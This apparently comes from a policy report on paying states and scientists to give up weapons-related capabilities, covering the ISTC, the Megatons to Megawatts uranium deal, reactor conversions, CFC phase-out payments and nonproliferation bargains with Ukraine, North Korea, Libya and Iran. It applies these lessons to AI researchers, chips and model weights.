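A senior Russian atomic energy official told GAO's auditors that the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists posed no risk. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev also decreed that Russia would withdraw from the Moscow center. By then most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died, and Russian security agencies had long suspected the center of helping foreign spies. They also disliked its tax-free status. The scientists wanted to keep the center but had lost their influence in the Kremlin.

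Russia agreed to let existing projects finish. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, 342 of the center's 448 projects in 2010 were in Russia. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, and that December an agreement made Kazakhstan the host, with headquarters in Astana. The center has since turned from paying weapons scientists to stay in their home countries to work such as biosafety courses in Central Asia and nuclear safety projects in Africa.

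The Kyiv center has lost its American support. A memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered the United States to leave the center but didn't list the one in Astana. The European Union still funds the Kyiv center. The American withdrawal comes at a bad time, because the war with Russia has again displaced Ukrainian researchers.

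### What an AI version would face

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who could build a frontier AI model, but labs' published credits give a rough idea. The Chinese lab DeepSeek named about 200 people on its paper about the R1 model in January 2025, and Google named more than 3,000 on its report about Gemini 2.5 later that year. These lists include many people who could not lead a large training run and leave out plenty of people elsewhere who could. The true number is probably in the thousands, well below the number of Soviet weapons scientists. AI researchers would also be easier to identify than the Soviet scientists were, since many have published under their own names.

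Pay is the bigger obstacle. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. All the money the Moscow center awarded in its first 17 years would cover eight such bonuses. Ordinary salaries are far lower, but in 2025 leading American labs commonly advertised research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year, not counting shares. A Russian scientist's grant paid about five times the average local wage. A grant of five times salary for a researcher earning $500,000 would cost $2.5 million a year, and 2,000 such grants would cost $5 billion a year, nearly 180 times what Congress gave the Energy Department's program in 2007.

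A payer might not need to spend that much, because someone earning $500,000 has less reason than an unpaid physicist to work for a pariah state. But then a grant wouldn't change much either. For researchers whom rich labs want to hire, private recruitment already serves the science centers' purpose, and the labs pay for it. It could even work better than a grant, because it draws people away from weaker labs, where a grant might have kept a team together.

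Recruitment doesn't reduce the dangers inside the rich labs, though, and it may make them worse by helping those labs go faster. It also passes over people who are good but not exceptional, even though stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model doesn't take a star researcher.

Knowledge of AI also spreads more easily than knowledge of bombs. Researchers change employers often, and California, where several leading labs are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Much of what researchers know also becomes public through papers and open-weight models. Just as a bomb designer was no use without plutonium or enriched uranium, an AI researcher needs compute, so a payer worried about a particular state would probably do better to keep chips from it than to pay researchers not to work there. The case for restricting chips instead will be stronger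 if AI systems take over AI research, because a state could then get much of the expertise by copying model weights.

The case for grants would be much stronger if governments stopped frontier development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose prohibiting research that advances toward superintelligence. A ban like that could end thousands of careers at once, as the Soviet collapse did, and the labs could no longer legally hire people to continue the work. Most of these researchers would have savings, so the work itself would tempt them more than the money. The Russian survey is a little promising here, because respondents liked dealing with foreign colleagues, and 61 percent said Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses.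 A payer could offer former AI researchers good colleagues and supervised access to compute for problems the ban still allowed.

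## How did purchase and conversion deals work?

A buyer of uranium can weigh it and measure its enrichment, whereas Western governments could rarely tell what their grants to weapons scientists had changed. In the largest purchase, the United States bought 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 bombs. Other deals involved buying a much smaller stock from Kazakhstan, converting research reactors to safer fuel, and paying developing countries to stop making gases that destroy the ozone layer.

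### Megatons to Megawatts

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at MIT, proposed in The New York Times that Moscow dilute surplus weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sell it to the United States. The START treaty, signed that July, would leave both countries with thousands of warheads they no longer needed, and the Soviet nuclear industry was short of money. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993 and expected Russia to earn about $12 billion over 20 years. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, in *Looking Back*, describe it as a commercial deal that suited both sides, whereas the Nunn-Lugar program made Russia a recipient of aid.

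Each government appointed a state-owned company to carry out the deal, with the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) as buyer and Russia's Tenex as seller. Russian plants did the diluting, because the isotopic mix of Russia's weapons uranium was secret and Russia wanted the work for its own staff. Workers mixed the HEU, as a gas, with uranium enriched to only 1.5 percent. They made this blendstock from the leftovers of earlier enrichment, which limited the share of uranium-234, an isotope that spoils reactor fuel. American inspectors, and later automatic instruments, checked the flow and enrichment in the pipes. USEC then sold the product to power companies.

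Dilution does not change the total amount of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If M tons of HEU at 90 percent go into P tons of product at 4.4 percent, the other P − M tons are blendstock at 1.5 percent, so

90M + 1.5(P − M) = 4.4P,

which rearranges to

P = M × (90 − 1.5) / (4.4 − 1.5).

For 500 tons of HEU, this gives about 15,260 tons of reactor-grade uranium. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, writing shortly before the last shipment, expected a total of 15,200 tons. USEC's closing figure, reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013), was only "more than 14,000" tons. The gap is probably due to the product's enrichment, because USEC ordered whatever enrichment levels its customers wanted. In a December 2000 audit, GAO counted 3,010 tons of product from 102.6 tons of HEU. That ratio fits an average enrichment of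 about 4.5 percent and would give some 14,700 tons over the whole deal.

Dilution alone would have been partly reversible, since more than half the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. But the Americans burned the fuel in their reactors, after which nobody could turn it back into warheads.

### The price disputes

The contract priced the fuel as if Russia had made it from natural uranium. About two-thirds of the price was for enrichment and one-third for the natural uranium an ordinary supplier would have needed. According to UxC, a nuclear fuel consultancy, the two companies failed to agree on a price for enrichment in 1994, and the first shipment arrived in June 1995, a year late.

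A 1996 law to privatize USEC caused more serious trouble. USEC stopped paying for the natural uranium and gave Russia an equal amount to sell for itself. But the law also limited how much of it Russia could sell in the United States, Europe had its own restrictions, and the world price was falling. Tenex refused to sell below a minimum price. Russia therefore went without much of the income it had expected, and it halted deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999.

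Congress responded in October 1998 with $325 million to buy the natural uranium from two years of deliveries. The Energy Department agreed to keep that uranium, and another 30 million pounds of its own, off the market for ten years. In March 1999 three Western companies took an option to buy the uranium from later deliveries. They exercised it in 2001, according to the Energy Department's timeline, *HEU Agreement*.

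GAO's delivery figures show how far Russia fell behind.

| Year | HEU to dilute (tons) | HEU diluted (tons) | USEC's payments for enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |
| 2000 | 30 | 27.9 (to October) | $443 million (to October) |

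By the end of 1999 Russia had fallen 19 tons behind, a fifth of what it should have diluted by then, though it later caught up. Some interruptions had nothing to do with the price. Faulty shipping cylinders contributed to one in 1999. In May 2000 Tenex stopped shipments because a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government might have seized the payments in an American court. President Clinton declared a national emergency to protect the payments.

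The buyer, USEC, also caused difficulties. The government sold it to investors in July 1998 for about $1.9 billion. USEC paid Russia a fixed price for enrichment, and its profits shrank when the market price fell below that level, although it still made money on the Russian fuel. In 1999 it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million. The Energy Department answered that USEC's real need might be "much lower, or zero," and USEC stayed. GAO found that the government had no plan for replacing it.

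USEC also had interests that conflicted with the deal. It ran its own enrichment plants, which were underused because Russian fuel made up more than half of its sales. It was also selling a large stock of natural uranium inherited from the US government, which probably helped push down the price that Russia depended on. To make up for the lower prices it wanted to pay Russia in future, USEC planned to buy newly made Russian fuel as well. That would have given Tenex more income without removing any weapons uranium, and GAO reports that the US government refused to approve it. In June 2002 the two governments approved a contract that tied the enrichment price to the market for the remaining years.

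By the time the last cylinders reached the United States in December 2013, USEC had paid about $8 billion. The Moscow Times (2013) quotes the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, as putting Russia's total revenue at about $17 billion. Most of the difference presumably came from sales of natural uranium. The $17 billion works out to $34,000 per kilogram of HEU, or $850,000 for each warhead's worth, and utilities that needed fuel anyway paid nearly all of it. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) reports that the deal supplied about a third of the enrichment that American reactors needed. The National Security Archive (2014) describes the deal as having no net cost to the American taxpayer. That is nearly right, but it leaves out the $325 million and the cost of the monitoring.

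Russian nationalists thought their country had sold too cheaply. At a parliamentary hearing in 1999 they called for withdrawal, but the parliament rejected the idea. The deal brought in almost 3 percent of federal revenue that year. Russia declined to extend it beyond 2013, saying its own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus HEU. This suggests that Russia might eventually have diluted some of the 500 tons without being paid. In the 1990s, though, it had no money to do so, and the HEU still in storage could be stolen.

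### Project Sapphire

The 1994 purchase of uranium from Kazakhstan was a single transaction, so there was no later price to dispute. The director of the metal plant at first told American diplomats only that he had some uranium. In December 1993 his messenger brought a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos." Washington did nothing for a month, and Kassenova suggests that it was preoccupied with Ukraine and North Korea. The following March an American diplomat and an engineer visited the stock, which was behind what RFE/RL describes as an antique-looking padlock, and took samples. That autumn a team of 31 Americans packed all 581 kilograms, working 12 hours a day, six days a week.

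Both governments kept the operation secret until the uranium was in Tennessee, because they feared that news of it might attract thieves or hostile buyers. The fear was reasonable, since the plant also held crates of beryllium, a metal used in warheads, that were addressed to Tehran but never sent. The Americans did not guard the secret well. They landed three huge military transports at a provincial airport, and some of the civilian experts discussed classified details in the hotel lobby and on open phone lines.

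The price is still uncertain. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994), Defense Secretary William Perry put the cost of the airlift at about $3 million but would not describe the compensation. Time's *Arms Control* cites a Pentagon source who put the compensation at about $100 million in cash and other assistance, while RFE/RL reports that it is believed to have been tens of millions. At the price per kilogram that Russia eventually earned, the uranium was worth only about $20 million as fuel. If Time's figure is correct, the United States paid roughly five times the commercial value, some of it in aid that it might have given Kazakhstan anyway. But the stock was enough for some 20 bombs, so $100 million would be only about $5 million per bomb.

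Perry also told reporters that the United States was "not in business or seeking to repeat this." Other holders of HEU were presumably listening, and a published price would have given them a starting figure for negotiations. The United States later diluted the uranium for civilian use. It has since helped Kazakhstan remove or dilute another 210 kilograms, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

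### Converting research reactors

Research reactors are a harder case than leftover submarine fuel because their operators want to keep running them. Since 1978 the United States has helped operators worldwide switch from HEU to LEU, often working with other countries, and has helped remove the old fuel. NNSA counted its 111th conversion or confirmed shutdown in December 2025. Many of the successes are closures, with an earlier tally in Nuclear News' *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* listing 71 conversions and 31 permanent shutdowns. According to the same article, the Nigerian reactor was the last of Africa's 11 operating research reactors to run on HEU.

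The main technical obstacle is matching the old fuel's performance. A reactor core has a fixed size, and researchers need about as many neutrons from it as before. LEU contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, so replacing fuel enriched to 90 percent requires fitting at least four and a half times as much uranium into the same space. Engineers therefore need much denser fuels, which must also withstand the core's heat and radiation.

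NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes a decade-long effort to convert a research facility at Kyoto University. One of the facility's three cores switched to a standard LEU fuel in 2024, but the other two needed a new alloy of uranium and molybdenum. A Korean institute made the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed it and sealed it in aluminum. The facility has been out of operation since 2021.

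The easier reactors were dealt with first, so progress has slowed. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money*, published around 2016, reported 95 conversions and shutdowns, with 61 more hoped for by 2035. About 16 of those 61 had happened by the end of 2025. Six high-performance reactors in the United States are among those still waiting for a new fuel, which makes it awkward for American officials to press other countries to hurry.

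Some holders keep their HEU for other reasons. South Africa converted its main research reactor but has kept roughly 200 kilograms of HEU from its former weapons program and turned down American offers to take it. Its officials see the stock as a national asset that could be used to make medical isotopes, and resent pressure from countries that keep far more. Libya held up a shipment of fuel in 2009 to press for concessions. A Venezuelan research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but its last 13.5 kilograms of HEU didn't leave the country until 2026. The removal took a few months, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026), and came shortly after the United States had ousted President Nicolás Maduro. The technology to remove the HEU had existed for decades, so politics was probably the obstacle.

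### Paying factories to stop making CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set deadlines for cutting the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam that destroy the ozone layer, but it offered developing countries no dedicated money. Zhao and Ortolano recount in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that Chinese ministries agreed not to sign until the treaty provided such money, and that India joined China in lobbying for a fund. Rich countries had reason to agree because both countries could have greatly expanded their CFC production. China also had reason to join, because the treaty barred members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members, and Chinese refrigerators were losing export markets as a result.

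In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely, with a 2010 deadline for developing countries, and created the Multilateral Fund, governed by a committee of seven developed and seven developing countries. Kelly (2004) explains in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* that the Fund pays "agreed incremental costs," the costs of compliance beyond what a country would have spent anyway. If a factory was about to buy a $300,000 foam machine and the CFC-free version costs $400,000, the incremental cost is $100,000. For a plant that has to close, most of the cost is lost profit. In India the Fund agreed to pay $82 million over ten years to compensate producers for losses as they cut output to meet annual ceilings, according to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000).

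Firms know their own costs and have an incentive to exaggerate them. In China, the World Bank and the government dealt with this problem by holding a yearly auction. Firms proposed how much CFC they would eliminate and at what cost. Those with the lowest cost per kilogram won contracts, so a firm that exaggerated its costs could lose to a cheaper rival. Payment depended on performance.

At first the Fund paid for projects at individual factories, which did nothing to limit China's total output. In 1996 the country's production of ozone-depleting substances was 94 percent above the government's own target. Industrial ministries collected the data, often late, and had an incentive to overstate consumption to qualify for more money. More than 1,000 small foam manufacturers received nothing, and many had never heard of the Fund.

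From the late 1990s, the Fund moved to agreements that covered a whole industrial sector and paid out each year only if the sector met that year's target. Local environmental offices also began to inspect firms and check their reports. Because the ceiling applied to the whole sector, one factory could not be paid to cut while another expanded. Later payments for destroying the gas HFC-23 lacked this safeguard.

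World Bank (2014) reports that China ended annual production of more than 100,000 tons and consumption of 110,000 tons of ozone-depleting substances with $440 million in grants, or roughly $4 per kilogram of annual production. China closed its last six CFC plants in July 2007, two and a half years early.

The Fund then turned to HCFCs, the less harmful gases that had replaced many CFCs. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) announced up to $380 million for China to stop producing HCFCs for industrial uses by 2030. The agreement also covers idle factories. Paying to close them guards against their owners restarting production, although on a strict reading the incremental cost is almost zero because an idle factory earns nothing.

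In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021), a campaign group, says field investigators soon found widespread illegal use in China's foam industry. CFC-11 was cheaper than the approved substitutes, and the Fund had missed the industry's small manufacturers in the 1990s. Chinese authorities cracked down. NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, reports that global emissions fell sharply in 2019 and that eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the decline, give or take 30 points. The illegal production seems to have come from new, hidden plants. Closing the six declared plants had removed the large producers but not the demand for a cheap foaming agent.

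### Why the successful deals worked

In these deals the payer could measure what it bought. USEC paid per unit of enrichment, and the Fund tied its payments to annual tonnages. Measurement worked best when there were few sites to check. Four Russian plants diluted all the uranium, but small workshops anywhere in China could make or use CFC-11. Scientists noticed the cheating there only from its effect on the atmosphere.

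The uranium deal produced fuel that could be sold, which made the deal far larger than any government would have been likely to fund and gave Russia a reason to resume deliveries after each interruption. But a saleable product is not enough by itself. The Russian defense ministry sold the heptyl at Krasnoyarsk before the Americans could process it. The uranium deal avoided this problem because Russia earned nothing until it delivered the diluted fuel. Relying on a market also exposed disarmament to falling prices, and Congress had to step in when the market failed.

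Where holders wanted to continue an activity, the payer needed a working replacement at a similar cost. Most research reactors could switch to LEU once suitable fuel existed, and those that couldn't still run on HEU. The foam makers had substitutes, but some went back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

Compute comes closer to meeting these conditions than other AI assets. A payer could resell the chips it bought, as USEC sold the Russian fuel, or rent them out, and so recover part of the price. Model weights are more like CFC-11 because they are easy to copy.

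## Can a deal last when the state giving something up fears for its security?

A deal is harder to keep when the state giving something up thinks it needs that thing for its security. Russia could sell 500 tons of bomb material because it still had thousands of warheads, and no country relies on refrigerator gas to deter an invasion. A state that gives up something it does rely on for security has to trust the payer for years afterward, when it has less to bargain with. This is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

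### The price of not arming

Suppose a state can build a weapon at a one-time cost k, and the weapon is then worth b to it every year, through safety from attack or a stronger hand in disputes. The state values a benefit next year at only d times the same benefit now, where d is a little below 1. A benefit of b every year, starting now, is therefore worth b / (1 − d) today. A rival offers to pay p a year for as long as the state does not arm. The state keeps the deal when

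p / (1 − d) ≥ b / (1 − d) − k,

which simplifies to

p ≥ b − k(1 − d).

With b = 10, k = 40 and d = 0.9, arming is worth 100 − 40 = 60. A payment of 6 a year forever is also worth 60, so the rival must pay at least 6 a year. If the weapon would harm the rival by 10 a year, both states are better off with any annual payment between 6 and 10 than with arming.

The rival keeps paying because the state would arm if the payments stopped. The table shows how the smallest workable payment changes with the circumstances, with d held at 0.9.

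| | b | k | Smallest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| The state scraps some of its equipment | 10 | 70 | 3 |
| Rebuilding costs as much as the weapon is worth | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| The threat to the state grows | 15 | 40 | 11 |
| The state already has the weapon | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the deal makes the state scrap equipment, so that starting again would cost 70, the payer can cut the payment to 3 and the state will do nothing about it. Once rebuilding costs 100 or is impossible, the payer can stop paying altogether. Scrapping the equipment protects the payer from a state that would take the money and arm anyway, but it exposes the state to nonpayment. A state that saw this coming would want the whole 60 before it gave anything up, which would put the payer at risk instead. Small steps, each with its own payment, reduce what either side can lose at once, but one side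 must still act last and could fail to deliver.

The bottom two rows matter for deals with frightened states. A payment of 6 that was fair at signing is no longer enough if a neighbor turns hostile and b rises to 15. A state that already has the weapon can't save the cost of building it, so it wants 10 minus its upkeep costs.

### When rivals can strike a deal

The inequality simplifies a richer model from Spaniel (2019), *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of *Bargaining Over the Bomb*. In that model, two rival states negotiate repeatedly with no end date, and the rising state can pay to build a weapon that shifts the balance of power. It doesn't build if its rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if the weapon costs too much (a k above 100 in the example). Otherwise, the rival offers concessions at once and the rising state accepts them. The deal lasts because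 the rising state would start building if the concessions stopped.

If such deals are available, it is puzzling that states ever arm. Spaniel gave two main explanations in *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a talk on the same research. One is the commitment problem. A state that expects to lose the ability to build a bomb knows that its rival will then stop paying, so it builds while it can. *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (Spaniel, 2019) applies this to the Soviet Union. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to threaten another war credibly, but the Soviet Union feared that this would change, and it tested a bomb in 1949.

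The other explanation is that the payer may not know how much arming would cost the holder. Suppose the cost could be either 40 or 20. A payment of 8 satisfies the holder in either case, but 6 is enough only if the cost is 40. If the chance of the lower cost is q, offering 6 costs the payer an average of 6(1 − q) + 10q = 6 + 4q a year, which is less than 8 whenever q is below one half. So a sensible payer may make an offer that has almost an even chance of failing.

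Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), are more pessimistic about timing. In their model, a deal is possible only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict, and deals usually come when a program is either rudimentary or seemingly close to success. The payer can enforce a late deal with the threat of immediate war rather than just sanctions, but it must offer more. A state that expects this generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep working on its program. Bas and Coe find support for these predictions in the history of nuclear deals. A payer known for generous late offers could therefore find early deals harder to get.

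### What the statistics add

Since 1945, three times as many states have started and then stopped a nuclear weapons program as have acquired the bomb, according to *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement. Many of those that stopped had their own reasons, so payment can't explain every case.

In *Delaying Doomsday*, Rupal Mehta (2020) tried to separate the effects of outside pressure and rewards. She tested six hypotheses with data that tracked every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity, including the political, military and economic rewards and the economic and military punishments each received. She also compared the programs of India, Iran and North Korea in detail. Her main finding is that states are most likely to stop when they face sanctions and the threat of military force, and also receive rewards that let their leaders save face at home. A change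 of leader also affects how likely they are to stop.

Using data for 1945 to 2012, Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, found by contrast that lasting offers of cooperation did the most to make states cut back their nuclear programs, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. In an earlier presentation, Petrovics (2018) estimated that, in the short term, attacking a state with an active program multiplied by 2.7 the odds that it would reduce its enrichment facilities, and by 3.4 the odds that it would expand them. Iraq, for example, stepped up its weapons work after Israel bombed one of its reactors.

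Mehta looks at whether states end their programs, while Petrovics looks at yearly changes in the number and size of their plants. Both studies rely on a small number of countries. Governments also attack and sanction the programs that worry them most, so it is hard to separate the threat's effect from what would have happened anyway. In a review of Mehta's book, Thangam points out that she records sanctions only as present or absent, and that fear of attack is one reason states want nuclear weapons. Both studies support the idea that rewards can help, but neither shows how much a payer should offer.

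### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil, part of the third-largest arsenal in the world. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power plants, starting with 100 tons within ten months. The United States gave Russia $60 million toward the work as an advance on its payments for uranium diluted from bomb-grade material. That March, President Clinton promised Ukraine $700 million in aid, half of it for dismantling weapons.

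Ukraine also wanted protection. In Budapest in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their promises. American officials insisted on the word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for allies they had a duty to defend.

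The exchange of goods worked. The fuel arrived, and the last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996. But Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, stayed away when Ukraine called for the promised consultations, and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Many Ukrainians have concluded that the nuclear weapons their country gave up were the one thing that would have kept Russia out. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent for this reason. Others reply that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, the missiles were built to reach North America rather than a neighbor, and the warheads needed regular servicing in Russian plants. On this view, Ukraine got fuel, aid and recognition for weapons that would have become useless within years. Bell (2023) counts the outcome among the successes of American nonproliferation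 policy.

The second view seems mostly right about 1994, though Ukraine had factories that designed and built Soviet missiles, and with enough time and money it might have gained control of some weapons. But it was nearly bankrupt and under pressure from both Washington and Moscow. In the inequality, b was low in 1994 and the cost of building up a usable arsenal was high, so a modest payment was enough. When b rose twenty years later, Ukraine no longer had nuclear weapons to withhold.

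The United States, which organized the deal and paid for much of it, kept its financial promises. Russia, the signatory that had collected the warheads, attacked Ukraine. Bradley Smith attributes the 2022 invasion partly to a separate commitment problem, in which a state that expects its position to weaken may prefer fighting now to negotiating later. A payer can promise its own good behavior and perhaps its help, but it can't guarantee that a third country will stay friendly.

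### North Korea

North Korea's deal was easier to reverse. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. It agreed to dismantle all of them later. In return, it was to receive two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The target date for these was 2003, and North Korea was to receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. The United States also promised to ease sanctions, to move toward normal relations and to give formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

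The United States spent about $400 million, most of it on fuel oil. South Korea and Japan paid for most of the reactor project, which had cost about $1.5 billion when it ended. Oil shipments often came late, and the builders poured the first reactor's concrete only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil shipments stopped in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted the old reactor within months. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

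Lawrence says American analysts have often dismissed the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea as appeasement that was bound to fail, and that this view, which Lawrence disputes, has shaped policy toward both North Korea and Iran. Critics can point out that North Korea took the oil while it began enriching uranium, a second route to the bomb, and that it kept asking to be paid for further concessions, such as a halt to missile exports. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the enrichment came after the United States had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. By its account, the deal froze the plutonium program for eight years.

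Both sides hedged, and each took the other's hedging as proof of bad faith. North Korea could wait because it had frozen its reactor instead of destroying it, which kept k, the cost of building weapons, low. When the oil shipments stopped, it began to build weapons, as Spaniel's model predicts. The freeze was still worth a lot. The deal cost the United States only about $50 million a year, and without the freeze North Korea might have had a large stock of plutonium by 2002.

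### Libya

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. It had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and American and British agents had intercepted a shipment bound for Libya. In January 2004 a plane took the most sensitive equipment and documents to Tennessee. Libya received very little money in return, but its isolation ended. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, and Western oil companies returned. Libya had agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the families of those killed when its agents blew up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988.

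In 2011 Libyans rose against their leader, Muammar Qaddafi. NATO aircraft bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October. CNAS notes that this came only eight years after he had traded the program for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. While the bombing was still going on, North Korea's government publicly described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to invade.

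But most of Libya's centrifuges were still in crates when it agreed to disarm, and it had no bomb and probably wouldn't have had one by 2011. NATO governments said they were protecting civilians in Benghazi, and the disarmament deal had never promised Qaddafi help against his own people. He also gained several years of oil investment from the deal. Analysts disagree about why he agreed to it. Some stress fear after the American invasion of Iraq, and others stress the long diplomacy over Lockerbie, which had started well before the invasion.

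Still, Libya fits the third row of the table. Apart from some leftover uranium, which it used as leverage in 2009, it had nothing it could restart or threaten to restart when relations soured. NATO might have acted more cautiously against a state with even a frozen program. If other governments even suspect this, the next deal becomes more expensive.

### Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It shipped 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. In return it mainly received sanctions relief, which let it sell oil freely and use tens of billions of dollars of its own money that had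 been stuck in foreign banks. In 2016 the United States also paid $8.6 million for 32 tons of Iranian heavy water, which is used in reactors that can make plutonium. Mehta attributes the agreement to the inducements and to the election of President Hassan Rouhani, who gave them an opening.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the deal's limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

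Supporters of the deal say that the payer simply broke its word and got the result it had paid to avoid. Opponents say that the deal's temporary limits only postponed the problem, that it left out Iran's missiles, and that the money it freed helped Iran arm militias abroad. These objections explain why a new president disliked the terms, but not why ending the payment would produce better ones, unless one expected pressure to achieve what payment hadn't. In the models, each state is a single player with steady aims, and a payer whose policy can change with each election is a much less reliable partner.

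Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants. Another war began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That June, the United States and Iran reached an interim memorandum. AzerNEWS's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reports that Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium on site under international supervision. Talks on a permanent deal would last 60 days, and the United States and its allies would discuss a $300 billion reconstruction fund. But the draft waived sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

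The memorandum illustrates the commitment problem. Iran would struggle to undo the dilution because most of its enrichment plants are in ruins, but a president could cancel the waivers in a day. By October, renewed talks on ending the war had run into difficulty over the same uranium, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran's enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026).

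Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let them inspect. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador called the criticism victim-blaming, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. A state that fears another attack has a reason to hide where its uranium is. The attacks probably raised both the cost of an Iranian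 bomb and its value to Iran's leaders, so they may not have made a deal any cheaper.

### A state that relies on AI for its defence

Suppose a payer asks a government to give up AI systems that its military uses to find targets or defend its networks. The government already has them, so giving them up saves no building costs, and it probably expects b to grow as the technology improves. It will want yearly payments that start close to the full value and increase over time. Money is also a poor substitute for safety, because a government that loses a war may not survive to spend it.

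Each side's risk depends on the asset. If the holder keeps a hidden copy of model weights, k is close to zero and the payer has almost no protection. With chips, the holder bears the risk, because export controls might stop it from buying replacements.

Even a freeze on an AI program would be hard to reverse, because an idle program falls behind. North Korea's reactor, by contrast, worked about as well after eight years of disuse as before. If the compute sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will be 16 times larger after three years. A state that paused for that long could restart its old chips but would be far behind its rivals. The payer could then cut its payments almost as safely as if the state had destroyed its program, and a cautious government would foresee this before signing.

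Payers could offer terms that shift some of the risk back to themselves. They could give several years' money to a neutral third party, which would release it as the holder complied, so that one election couldn't end the payments. They could also supply defensive AI to replace the systems they wanted withdrawn. That would work better if the replacement ran on hardware in the holder's country, since otherwise the payer could switch it off in a crisis. But each of these concessions also makes it easier for the holder to cheat.

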